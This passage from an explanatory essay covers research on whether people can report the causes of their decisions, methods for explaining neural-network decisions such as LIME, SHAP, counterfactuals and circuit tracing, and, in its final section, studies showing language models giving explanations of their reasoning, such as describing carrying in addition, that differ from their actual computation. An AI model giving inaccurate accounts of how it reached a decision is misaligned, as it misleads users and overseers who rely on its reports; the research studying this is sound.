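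According to Nisbett and Wilson, both groups were drawing on the same common beliefs about what influences people. People commonly believe that good grades suggest intelligence, and grades do influence how they judge it. If a man says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there, Nisbett and Wilson suspect that he has asked himself why people in general enjoy parties, then quickly checked that people he strongly disliked weren't at this one. In this account, his only advantage over an observer is that he can make that check.

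The argument is good, but the figures support it less than they appear to. Each correlation rests on only five pairs of numbers, the average report and the average effect for each of five factors. Averages can also hide what individuals know about their own decisions. Suppose neat handwriting makes one loan officer more lenient and another stricter by the same amount, and each knows this about himself. The average effect and the average report are then both zero. An outsider who guessed "no effect" would match both averages, even though each officer knew something about himself that the outsider didn't.

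Smith and Miller objected in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* (1978) that several of these studies had used the wrong statistical tests. When they reanalysed the Nisbett and Bellows data, they found clear evidence that the readers had access to their own mental processes. They also thought Nisbett and Wilson had made their claim impossible to refute and had never defined the "processes" that people supposedly cannot report. It looks suspicious to count wrong reports as evidence against access and correct ones as lucky guesses. The comparison with observers partly answers this objection, since a report more accurate than the observers' would count against the theory. Smith and Miller recommended that researchers ask under what conditions people have access, rather than whether they have it.

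### Explaining a choice one didn't make

Most of these experiments can show that a group's reasons are wrong, but not that any one person's are. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues used a card trick to avoid this limitation in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005). They showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. After some of the choices, the experimenter slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked why the person had chosen it. In three of the fifteen trials, he used a hidden second card to hand over the rejected face instead.

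People noticed the swap at once in only about 13% of these cases. The figure rises to about 26% if we include cases where they said later that they had suspected something. In the other cases, they explained why they had preferred a face they had turned down a few seconds before. One man said he liked earrings, but the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any.

The earrings cannot have been his reason, so his answer is a clear case of confabulation, even without a comparison between groups. The researchers also compared the explanations people gave after a swap with those they gave for their real choices, and found little difference in how detailed, emotional or certain they were. So the loan officer's confidence may give the tiler little evidence that the explanation is right. The experiment doesn't show that people also invent the reasons for their real choices, because a true account and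 a false one can sound alike. The man may have first misremembered which face he chose. If he believed he had chosen the woman with the earrings, he would naturally look at her picture for the reason. Later experiments suggest that accepting a swap can also affect what people choose next.

An even more striking example comes from "split-brain" patients. Surgeons sometimes treated severe epilepsy by cutting the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. An experimenter can then show a picture to one half without the other seeing it, and usually only the left half can speak. *The Integrated Mind* (1978), by Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux, describes a patient whose left half saw a chicken's claw while his right half saw a snowy scene. When asked to point to related pictures, he pointed to a chicken with his right hand, which the left half controls, and to a shovel with his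 left hand. His left half had not seen the snow, and he explained that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

The speaking half of the patient's brain had not seen the snow, but he didn't say he didn't know why he had picked the shovel. This shows that a person can explain an action fluently without any information about its cause. It doesn't show how often people do this when the halves of their brains are connected.

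### Better questions

Ericsson and Simon thought people's reports were inaccurate mostly because of how researchers had asked for them. In their theory, people can report what they paid attention to while thinking, as long as it is still in short-term memory, which loses its contents within seconds. If they have to answer later, they must search long-term memory, which is slower and less reliable. If they never paid attention to the thing in question, they can only infer an answer, which may be wrong.

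Many of the questions in Nisbett and Wilson's review encouraged people to infer their answers rather than remember them. Answering "Why did you take more shock than average?" requires a comparison with other people, which a man's memory of his own thoughts doesn't contain. Other researchers asked what people would have done in different circumstances, which nobody can remember because it never happened. Ericsson and Simon complain that most of the researchers waited too long to ask their questions, but Nisbett and Wilson say that they usually asked immediately, often within seconds.

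Nisbett and Wilson also interpret the same experiments differently from Ericsson and Simon. In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold both at once, and asked people to tie the ends together. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier casually brushed against a cord and set it moving, and many of them had the idea within a minute. Fewer than a third mentioned this hint when he asked how they had thought of it. When he also twirled a weight on a cord, which didn't help anyone, people credited that instead. Nisbett and Wilson take this to show that even the correct reports were guesses. Ericsson and Simon point out that everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step mentioned the hint. The rest said the solution had come to them all at once, so they may have had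 no intermediate thoughts to remember.

Reports that people make during a task are much more accurate. Ericsson and Simon cite an experiment in which people sorted illustrated cards and stated their rule as they went along. They put the card where their rule required on all but 11 of more than 34,000 trials. This was an easy case, though, because they were working with rules they could put into words, and saying a rule aloud may have helped them stick to it. A loan officer who feels uneasy about a file might have little to say while he reads it.

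In *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?* (2013), Claire Petitmengin and colleagues tested whether skilled questioning could help people describe how they had made a decision. They repeated the experiment with the swapped faces, but for some of the choices an interviewer brought people back to the moment of choosing, asked what they had looked at and what happened next, and steered them away from general explanations. With this help, people detected the swap 80% of the time. The researchers agreed that people are usually unaware of how they decide, but concluded that they can become aware of it with the right effort. This conclusion is open to doubt, because describing a choice in detail probably helps people remember the face, and a person can remember which face he chose without knowing what made him choose it.

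Poor questions can also make people seem less aware than they are. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, proposed that a test of awareness should be reliable, cover the information that people actually use, be given as soon as possible after the decision, and be sensitive enough to detect everything they know. Many famous results don't meet this standard. In a gambling experiment by Antoine Bechara and colleagues (1997), players drew cards from four decks, two of which lost money in the long run, and they began to avoid the bad decks before they could explain why. But the experimenters had asked only broad questions about the game. When Tiago Maia and James McClelland (2004) asked detailed questions about each deck, players who avoided the bad ones could usually say which were better.

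Some psychologists thought that Newell and Shanks had gone too far. Sher and Winkielman (2014) granted that the evidence for unconscious influence is only as good as the test of awareness, but said Newell and Shanks had understated how much there is. McLaren, Dunn and colleagues (2014), in *Why decision making may not require awareness*, agreed that research had not established an "intelligent cognitive unconscious", but warned against concluding that nothing influences decisions unconsciously. The stockings experiment is a good example of an unconscious influence that isn't intelligent, since a habit of preferring whatever one looked at last can change what people buy.

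### Comparing reported weights with fitted ones

Goldberg found the weights that best reproduced each clinician's ratings. Psychologists can compare these with the weights clinicians think they give each score. By 1971 they had made such comparisons several times, mostly with clinical psychologists and stockbrokers. A review that year by Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein found serious discrepancies in every study that allowed the comparison. Nisbett and Wilson were more impressed that the two sets of weights agreed at all, because they had found so little accuracy elsewhere. They explained the agreement by saying that clinicians and brokers learn in their training which factors should count. A stockbroker may therefore know his own weights no better than he knows another broker's.

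These studies also assumed that everyone decides by a weighted sum. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) dropped this assumption. The researchers had Americans make a hundred choices, each between two rental homes described in a table of nine features, such as size, kitchen and nearby traffic. Another group chose between real films. The researchers told people to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report it afterwards.

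The researchers then looked for the weights and the method that best explained each person's choices. Some people seemed to weigh every feature, while others used a shortcut, such as judging by one feature. Two loan officers who consider yes-or-no factors can use different methods and still agree on every file, but when features are graded, the methods can lead to different choices. Someone who judges only by size will choose a slightly larger home even if it is worse in every other way, while someone who weighs every feature won't. Only 40% of the participants fitted the method of weighing every feature, which the older studies had assumed everyone used.

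Afterwards, each person reported how much they had cared about each feature. To test for privileged access, the researchers showed each person in a new group all of one earlier participant's choices and paid them to guess that participant's weights accurately. The table gives the average correlation with the fitted weights.

| | Homes | Films |
|---|---|---|
| People's reports of their own weights | 0.80 | 0.57 |
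| Observers' guesses | 0.63 | 0.32 |

In a second study of homes, the correlation for people's own reports was 0.86. About half the people choosing homes used a single feature, which is easy to report, but the rest also did well, averaging 0.75 and 0.82 in the two studies. A sample of 147 decision scientists predicted a much lower average of 0.44 for the studies of homes, and the senior faculty among them predicted only 0.32.

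People were less accurate in reporting their method. Between 35% and 47% of them were right, depending on the study, compared with the 17% or so expected from guessing among six possible answers. They were again somewhat more accurate than the observers.

Here the people who made the choices were more accurate than the observers, contrary to what Nisbett and Wilson expected. Morris and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that people have some direct awareness of how they choose, but they acknowledge others. For example, a woman who has known for years that she hates small homes could report this correctly without having noticed anything about her last hundred choices. Such prior knowledge doesn't seem to fully explain the result, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they resembled the person they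 were guessing about. The researchers suggest a stricter test, in which subtle visual cues change how people choose and people are then asked to report the change. This would be much closer to the stockings experiment, where people failed to report what had influenced their choices.

Individual accuracy varied widely around the averages, from almost perfect to worse than chance. People who considered themselves introspective were no more accurate than anyone else. In a student thesis on food choices, Farber (2026) found that people had only limited awareness of what influenced their decisions. However, the influence of nine features is hard to estimate from 27 choices per person, and even a perfect report won't match a bad estimate. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) examined whether language models can describe their own decisions.

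### What the loan officer can and cannot tell the bank

Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they were paying attention to, how they felt, what they planned, and what intermediate conclusions they reached. Ericsson and Simon, on the other side of the debate, point out that their own theory says people can report these same things. So the officer can probably tell the bank that he looked at the tiler's debts, that they worried him, and that he thought about her income before refusing. He can probably also say whether her debts or her income mattered more to him, if both were set out clearly in the file and he considered them deliberately. But the best evidence for this comes from low-stakes choices between homes or between films, and Morris and colleagues expect people to be less accurate about choices involving other people, where they may not want to know about their own biases.

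The loan officer is much less likely to notice influences that don't seem like reasons at all. Nisbett and Wilson's examples include order, so the tiler's file may have looked worse because it followed three excellent ones. They also include the setting, such as a noisy office, which people tend to overlook until someone asks about it and may then blame too readily. People also overlook things that didn't happen, so a missing letter from the tiler's last lender may have counted against her without the officer thinking about it. And people look for causes as large as the effect, so he is unlikely to suspect that a smudge led him to turn down a business.

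He will usually be right about why he decided if the bank has taught him what should count and corrects him when he strays from it. Nisbett and Wilson wouldn't regard this as access to his own mind, since he may only be repeating what he was taught. The tiler may not care how he knows, as long as he is right. But if his answer comes from the bank's training manual, she could have learned as much by reading it, and she couldn't learn from either about a case in which he departed from it.

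The bank will learn the most from the officer by asking him what he looked at and thought right after he reads a file, and only about that file. It shouldn't ask him whether he would have approved the tiler if she had been a teacher, because he has no memory of that case. The bank can learn more about that by giving its officers altered files.

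## Methods for explaining a neural network's decision

The bank can run a loan network on as many altered files as it likes, and it can inspect the network's internal workings. Researchers have developed explanation methods based on each approach. Most methods in use produce a *post hoc explanation*, which a separate procedure generates after the decision. Users hope the explanation is *faithful*, meaning that it names the factors the network actually used.

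This is hard to check in a large network because nobody knows those factors in advance. It is easier to check in the two-weight neuron, which approves an applicant only if he has both steady income and low debt. Suppose the neuron refuses a roofer who has neither, and the bank uses three popular methods to explain the refusal.

### A straight line near one case

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a method for explaining any classifier's decisions without examining its internal workings. LIME approximates the network with a weighted sum that only has to be accurate for cases similar to one applicant's. It resembles Goldberg's formulas for modeling clinicians' judgments, but Goldberg fitted each formula to hundreds of real patients, while LIME fits each weighted sum to altered copies of a single applicant's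 file.

The program makes many altered copies, runs the network on each, and gives each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original. Then it looks for the formula g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here f(z) is the network's output for the altered copy z, g(z) is the formula's output, and π(z) is the copy's weight. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, which in practice limits the formula to a few factors. Ribeiro and colleagues set π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original file and σ controls how quickly the weight falls as D increases.

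The roofer's file has two factors, so there are only four possible files and the bank can use them all. Write 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. If the four files count equally, the best fit is

−1/4 + 1/2 × steady income + 1/2 × low debt

This gives −1/4 for the roofer, 1/4 for someone with one factor and 3/4 for someone with both. Every value is off by 1/4, and no other weighted sum has a smaller total squared error.

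But LIME is meant to be local, so files unlike the roofer's should count for less. With ordinary straight-line distance and a suitable σ, each changed factor halves a file's weight. The roofer's own file then has weight 1, the two files with one change have 1/2 each, and the file with both changes has 1/4. Now the best fit is

−1/9 + 1/3 × steady income + 1/3 × low debt

The number for income is the weighted share of files with low debt, because income makes a difference only in those files. Their combined weight is 3/4 out of a total of 9/4, so the share is 1/3. If each change cut the weight to a tenth, the number would be 1/11, and it would approach 0 as the neighbourhood shrank. So the explanation depends on σ, which the user chooses.

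LIME can still expose faults. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a program that classified online posts as Christian or atheist with 94% accuracy on posts it hadn't seen. LIME showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in many message headers. In the training data, 99% of the posts containing that word were in the atheist group. Anyone who reads that explanation can see that the program won't work elsewhere, which the accuracy figure didn't show.

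### Dividing up the difference

The SHAP method divides the credit or blame for an output among the inputs. It uses Shapley values, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley invented in the early 1950s for dividing the proceeds of cooperation. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, illustrate them with a shared taxi ride. If Alice calls the taxi, the ride costs 10 dollars, and picking up Bob adds 10. If Bob, who has a worse customer rating, calls the taxi, the ride costs 15 dollars, and picking up Alice adds 5. Alice adds 10 dollars in one order and 5 in the other, so her share of the 20 dollars is the average, 7.50, and Bob's is 12.50.

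Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied this to networks, with the inputs as the passengers. The value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

M is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i. The second is the change in output when i is added to S. With thirty inputs, there are over 500 million sets S for each input, so programs usually estimate the values from a sample.

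The function v(S) is the output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have values the user chooses, usually an average over past customers. Suppose the bank instead compares the roofer with one approved applicant, whose income and debts both qualify. With none of the roofer's values filled in, the output is 1. Filling in either his income or his debts lowers it to 0, and filling in the other leaves it there. Each factor therefore changes the output by −1 when it comes first and by 0 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, −1/2.

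The same calculation gives each factor −1/8 when the roofer is compared with the average of all four possible files, which is 1/4. Both pairs of numbers are correct, because the first divides up the gap between the roofer and a successful applicant and the second divides up his gap from the average.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values have all three of the following properties. The values add up to the difference between the network's output for the applicant and its output for the comparison. Missing inputs get a value of zero. If the network changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, that input's value doesn't fall. They also showed that LIME's procedure yields Shapley values with a particular choice of weights, which forces the linear model to match the network's output exactly for both the applicant and the comparison.

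### The smallest change that would help

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people how little would have had to be different for them to get the decision they wanted. In their example, a refused borrower has an income of £30,000 and learns that £45,000 would have been enough. A computer can find such a change by searching for an altered file x′ that minimises

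λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the original file, y′ is the output the applicant wants, and d is the distance between the two files. The program keeps raising λ until the output is close enough to y′. Training changes a network's weights to suit the files, whereas this search leaves the weights alone and changes the file.

The choice of d, the measure of distance between the original input and the changed one, strongly affects the explanation. Wachter and colleagues recommend dividing the change in each feature by the median absolute deviation, a measure of how much people typically differ on that feature, and adding up the results. They tried several distances on a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades, looking for the nearest change that would give each student an average prediction. One student had a grade-point average of 3.7 and an entrance exam score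 of 48. With plain straight-line distance, the nearest change gave her an impossible grade-point average of −1.6. With the recommended distance, her grade-point average stayed the same and her exam score fell to 32.4.

Wachter and colleagues give examples in which the smallest change that would have altered the network's predictions for black students included becoming white, so those predictions depended on race. They also point out that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one of the ways the output depends on the student's file.

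Only one of the other three possible files leads to approval, so it is the roofer's nearest counterfactual however distance is measured. It changes both factors, since he would have got the loan only with steady income and low debt. The tiler already has steady income, so her nearest counterfactual changes only her debts. She can act on that or use it to contest the refusal.

### Why the answers differ

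| | Steady income | Low debt |
|---|---|---|
| Changing this factor alone | still refused | still refused |
| Nearest counterfactual | change it | change it |
| Shapley value against an approved applicant | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| Linear fit, all files equal | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Linear fit, weight halved per change | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The minus signs are only a convention, since the Shapley values measure the effect of lacking a factor and the fits measure the effect of having it. The other differences are real, even though we know the whole rule and every calculation is right, because each row answers a different question. If the roofer wants to know what he should change, he needs the counterfactual. A Shapley value doesn't predict what happens when one factor changes, so he would be wrong to conclude from the −1/2 next to "steady income" that a steady job would get him halfway to a loan. He would still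 be refused if that were the only change.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes logic-based explanations that list a smallest set of inputs sufficient to guarantee the output, whatever the other inputs may be. The roofer's refusal has two such explanations, his irregular income and his debts, because each guarantees a refusal by itself. So a clerk who writes "refused because of irregular income" is right if this means that irregular income was enough for a refusal, but wrong if it means that the roofer would have got the loan with a steady income.

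The explanation also depends on which output is being explained. So far the output has been the decision, but the neuron first computes a sum, 0.8 for steady income plus 0.9 for low debt. Because the sum is linear, LIME recovers 0.8 and 0.9 exactly, however it weights the files, and the Shapley values against the approved applicant are −0.8 and −0.9. A bank that explains the sum will tell the roofer that his debts counted against him more than his income did, although the two count equally in the decision.

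### Testing an explanation against a broken network

For a real network, we have no known correct explanation to compare a proposed one with. Schuster and Boge call this the ground-truth problem in *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025). Researchers can get around this by damaging the network and checking whether the explanation changes.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes two tests of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network. One test replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards. The other trains a new network on the same images with shuffled labels, which it can only memorise. A map that looks the same after either change can't be showing what the original network learned.

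Guided backpropagation and a variant of GradCAM produced nearly the same maps after the network's weights were randomized. Their maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without a trained network. Ordinary GradCAM passed both tests, as did the plain gradient, which measures how much the output changes when each pixel changes slightly. Other methods gave mixed results. With integrated gradients, the shape of a bird was still visible after much of the network was randomized, so someone judging by eye might have accepted the map, even though its pattern of positive and negative values had changed completely.

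The results of the 2018 tests depend partly on the images used. If a picture contains a single object on a plain background, a trained network and a random one might both respond to the object, and a good method would then highlight it in both cases. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes experiments with images that contain two objects, only one of which determines the label. With these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and gave visibly different maps for a random network. Failing one of the 2018 tests is therefore weaker evidence against a method than it first seemed.

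### What the numbers cannot settle

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general limit on methods that are both *complete* and *linear*, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if the values it assigns to the inputs add up to the difference between the output and a baseline. It is linear if, when the output is a sum of separate functions of each input, the value it assigns to each input depends only on that input's function.

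The problem can arise in a network whose only input is monthly income. An applicant earns £2,000 and scores 0.4, and the comparison applicant earns £4,000 and also scores 0.4. Any complete method must therefore give income a value of 0.4 − 0.4 = 0. But the score might rise just above £2,000 and fall back later, or it might fall first and then recover. The applicant is about to get a small raise and wants to know whether it will increase or decrease her score, which she can't learn from the value because it is 0 in both cases.

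The theorem extends this to networks with many inputs. Suppose someone has to tell, using only the value the method assigns to an input, whether raising that input would raise or lower the score. Let p be her worst-case chance of being right when the score would rise, and q her worst-case chance when it would fall. If the network could be any of a fairly wide range of functions, then p + q is at most 1, which she could reach by tossing a coin. In the proof, Bilodeau and colleagues keep the network's behaviour near the applicant fixed and change it elsewhere until the method returns whatever value they like.

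This result concerns worst cases, and training might produce only well-behaved networks, so they also ran experiments on eight standard datasets, including one of credit applications, with ten networks for each. In almost all the experiments, SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance, both at identifying which direction of change would raise the output and at identifying which inputs the output was sensitive to. LIME and the plain gradient were sometimes much better on tabular data, but no method was much better than chance on images.

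The finding matters because people use Shapley values this way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials whose researchers took values near zero to mean that an entry requirement had no effect on patients' survival. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest changing the input and running the network again instead, many times if necessary. In one example, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect over 90% of the cases where ten inputs matter, with no false alarms, provided that the output can't change too steeply. This is the bank's method of altered files with many more runs.

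Létoffé and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. A rule has two yes-or-no inputs, A and B. If A is 1, the output is 1 whatever B is. If A is 0, the output is 1.5 when B is 1 and −0.5 when B is 0. When both inputs are 1, only a change in A can alter the output, yet SHAP, with all four input combinations as the comparison, gives A a value of 0 and B a value of 0.25. Adding A first raises the average output from 0.75 to 1, while adding it after B lowers the average from 1.25 to 1, so the two effects cancel. Létoffé and colleagues regard this as a flaw in the choice of v(S) and propose a replacement that uses their logical explanations. Arguably, SHAP has correctly described how this case differs from the average, but that is not what most people mean when they ask what mattered.

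### When the network changes but the data do not

Each time a bank retrains its network, training starts from random weights. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, argue that this alone can reverse an explanation. If income and the ratio of debt to income are correlated in the data, one network may rely mostly on income and the next mostly on the ratio, with equal accuracy. They say that over twenty retrainings, SHAP could rank income as the main factor about half the time and the ratio the other half. They found some kind of instability in 68% of 77 public datasets.

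Caraker and colleagues prove that if retraining a network can reverse the order of importance of two inputs, no ranking can reflect each network, stay the same across retrainings, and always put one input above the other. A ranking that is true of two networks with opposite orders can't be the same for both. Averaging over 25 or more networks gives stable results, but it reports the inputs as tied. Caraker and colleagues are independent researchers. A computer has checked their proofs, but this confirms only that the conclusions follow from their assumptions about how training behaves, not that those assumptions are true.

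Caraker and colleagues rightly don't blame SHAP for this. If the two networks rely on different inputs, an explanation that changed with them would be faithful. A refused applicant might still object that the reason in her letter depended on a random number, but her complaint would be about how the bank chooses its network.

Schuster and Boge suggest trusting an explanation more when several methods agree on it, provided that each method is also consistent across similar cases. They warn that all the methods may agree and still be wrong. In the roofer's case, the methods disagree even though all of them are right, so agreement is good evidence only between methods that measure the same thing.

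### Perfect explanations and useful ones

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that post hoc explanations are the wrong goal. She reasons that an explanation with perfect fidelity to a network would equal the network and make the original unnecessary, while any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. An explanation that agrees with the network in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the person reading it can't tell which group her case belongs to.

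The people who built these methods accept much of this. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that an explanation often can't be completely faithful unless it fully describes the model, and Lundberg and Lee write that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. Rudin concludes that banks and courts should use simple models from the start. She points to three short rules about age, sex and past offences that predicted rearrest in data from Florida about as well as COMPAS did. Her argument is strong where the data come in a table with meaningful columns. It is weaker for images and text, because simple models are hard to build for them, as Babic and colleagues note.

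Babic and colleagues similarly argue that LIME and SHAP only rationalise a network's decisions. LIME draws a different line for each applicant, because a straight line can touch a curve at one point but can't follow it everywhere. They conclude that the line doesn't show how the network works.

The philosopher Will Fleisher replied to objections of this kind in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022). Scientists often understand things using models they know to be false. The usual textbook model of a gas treats its molecules as points that don't attract each other, but it still explains why pressure rises when a sealed tin is heated. Fleisher argues that we should see methods like LIME as idealised models of the network, which can give real understanding even though they misdescribe it in some respects.

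The comparison with science seems right, but it only supports explanations whose falsehoods don't matter to the question being asked, and many explanations won't meet that condition. The account of the gas works because the size of the molecules hardly affects the pressure in the tin. Whether LIME's falsehoods are as harmless depends on what someone wants to know. The roofer's two linear formulas account for 2/3 and 1/2 of the variation in the decisions, but they omit what he needs to know, which is that neither factor helps without the other. If the bank's file had three hundred entries and an engineer wanted to know which of them the network used at all for people like him, she could learn this from a linear formula with 1/3 for two entries and 0 for the rest, and its linearity wouldn't make it less useful to her.

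Rudin's argument also has less force against explanations that don't try to imitate the network, because they can leave out nearly all of it without saying anything false. For example, "You would have been approved with low debt" is exactly true of the tiler, not just true 90% of the time.

### Tracing features inside the network

None of these methods shows how the network gets from the file to the decision. To find out, researchers have to look inside, and there they meet the problem that one neuron may respond to many unrelated things. Since about 2023 a popular approach has been to train a second, simpler network to rewrite the activity of the first. At a given point in the network, let a be the list of numbers that its neurons produce. The second network approximates it as

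a ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where b and the d's are fixed patterns of activity, and each f says how strongly one pattern is present. There may be millions of patterns, but training penalises both the error and the total of the f's, so that only a few are active at a time. Researchers call these patterns features. To name one, they read the texts on which it is strongest. If nearly all of those texts mention Texas, they call it a Texas feature.

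A plausible name for a feature is weak evidence that the feature reflects something the model learned. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoders in the same way that Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps. They applied the method to language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. By the usual automatic scores, the features were about as easy to interpret as those of trained models.

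A better way to test an explanation is to change a step in the network's computation and check whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a network that predicts the next words in a text. When they asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it answered "Austin". They traced how features inside the model influenced one another, and their diagram showed a path from Dallas to Texas, then from Texas and "capital" to Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", as it should if the diagram was right.

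This establishes more than altering the question would. Changing "Dallas" to "Oakland" in the question would also produce "Sacramento", but it wouldn't show whether the model works out the state first or has memorised a capital for every city. In the same way, the altered files couldn't show whether the officer adds points or checks income first.

The successful explanations cover only part of what the model does. In a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) report that when they replaced parts of a model with the corresponding simpler features, its prediction stayed the same in about half of cases. To study a particular text, they add the missing activity back as an error term, which makes the totals match the original model's but has no interpretation. Lindsey and colleagues say the diagrams gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the texts they tried,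 and their published cases come from that quarter. The method also doesn't explain why the model attends to some earlier words and not others, which may be the most important step in some answers.

Other researchers have measured how much of a single behaviour is due to a *circuit*, a small part of the network. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2022) studied how GPT-2, a small language model, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". It identified 26 components that together kept 87% of the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" when the rest were disabled. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller et al., 2024) found that such percentages can change a great deal depending on how components are disabled, for example by setting their output to zero or to its average value.

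One response is to build networks that are easier to trace, which is similar to Rudin's advice. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, trained small language models in which almost all the weights were zero. The circuits for simple tasks, such as closing a quotation in computer code with the right kind of mark, were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Such models take a lot of compute to train for what they can do, and these were far less capable than the models people use.

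### Many circuits for one behaviour

More than one circuit may account for all of a network's decisions. Suppose the bank's network contains two hidden neurons, A and B, and each fires only when an applicant has both steady income and low debt. The network approves anyone for whom at least one neuron fires, so it still gets all four decisions right if either neuron is removed. One researcher could publish A as the circuit for lending and another could publish B, each with a score of 100%.

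Intervening on one neuron at a time is even more misleading. Removing either A or B alone changes no decisions, which suggests that neither does anything. Removing both does change decisions, just as the roofer's income and debts made a difference only together. Real networks also contain components that can substitute for each other. When Wang and colleagues disabled some of the components that produced "Mary", others partly compensated.

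In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) looked systematically for multiple explanations of the same network's behaviour. They trained networks on simple logical rules, keeping them small enough to search exhaustively. They found many different circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour perfectly, and often several ways of interpreting the same circuit. They also started from procedures the network might be following, looked for parts of the network that matched, and found that more than one procedure fitted.

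The features themselves vary too. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained the simplifying network repeatedly on the same model, changing only its random starting point. In one set of about 131,000 features, only 30% were shared across runs. Caraker and colleagues compared different networks, whose explanations had reason to differ, but these runs all described the same model. The descriptions might all be accurate, as different maps of a city can be, but a researcher who finds a "debt" feature shouldn't assume that it is one of the parts the network is made of.

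How much this matters depends on what someone plans to do with the circuit. The bank can name either A or B to the roofer, since both give the right answer for every file he could submit. An engineer who wants to stop the network from using the rule has to find both. If she knows only about A and deletes it, the network will keep making the same decisions.

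## What language models say about their own decisions

Pomerleau's steering network could not explain why it swerved at the bridge, but a language model will answer when asked about its decisions. Suppose the bank replaces its loan officer with a language model. The model reads the tiler's file and refuses the loan, and when a clerk asks why, it writes a clear paragraph about her debts. The tiler would find this paragraph much easier to follow than a diagram of features, but it may have little to do with how the model reached its decision. To test whether such explanations are accurate, researchers have adapted several experiments that psychologists use on people.

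### Learning to explain by imitation

A language model learns by predicting the next word in an enormous amount of human writing, and in much of that writing people explain what they did. Developers then train it to give answers that people rate highly. They don't normally check the model's explanations against its computation at either stage. After refusing a loan, the model might write about debts because that is what lenders usually write. Nisbett and Wilson suspected that people explain their own behaviour from common beliefs about what influences people. We have more reason to suspect this of language models, because we know they learned to explain decisions from people's explanations.

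Lindsey and colleagues, who traced the "Austin" answer in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a clear case in arithmetic. When they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, it answered 95. Their diagram showed two paths working in parallel. One estimated the sum at somewhere near 92. The other used only the last digits, and gave a 5 because a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 always ends in 5. Neither path could have produced the answer alone, since the first left several numbers possible and the second fitted 85 and 105 as well as 95. Together they gave 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

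When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. Schools teach this method and many texts describe it. The diagram of the model's computation, however, showed no carrying. Lindsey and colleagues think the model learned to add by getting sums right, and separately learned to explain addition by imitating written explanations. Their tracing method misses part of what a model does, so it might have missed a carrying step, but the two paths they found are enough to give 95.

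A language model that describes itself as a transformer, the usual design for such models, is correct, but it may only be repeating what its developers trained it to say. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) uses this example and sets stricter conditions for self-knowledge. The description must be accurate, and it must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different description. The model must not have inferred the state from its own earlier output, and it must have registered the state internally before describing it. A model might fail the last condition if researchers stimulate the neurons that lead it to write "love" and then ask what it is thinking about. It may answer "I am thinking about love" only because the stimulation makes it likely to write that word at the end of the sentence.

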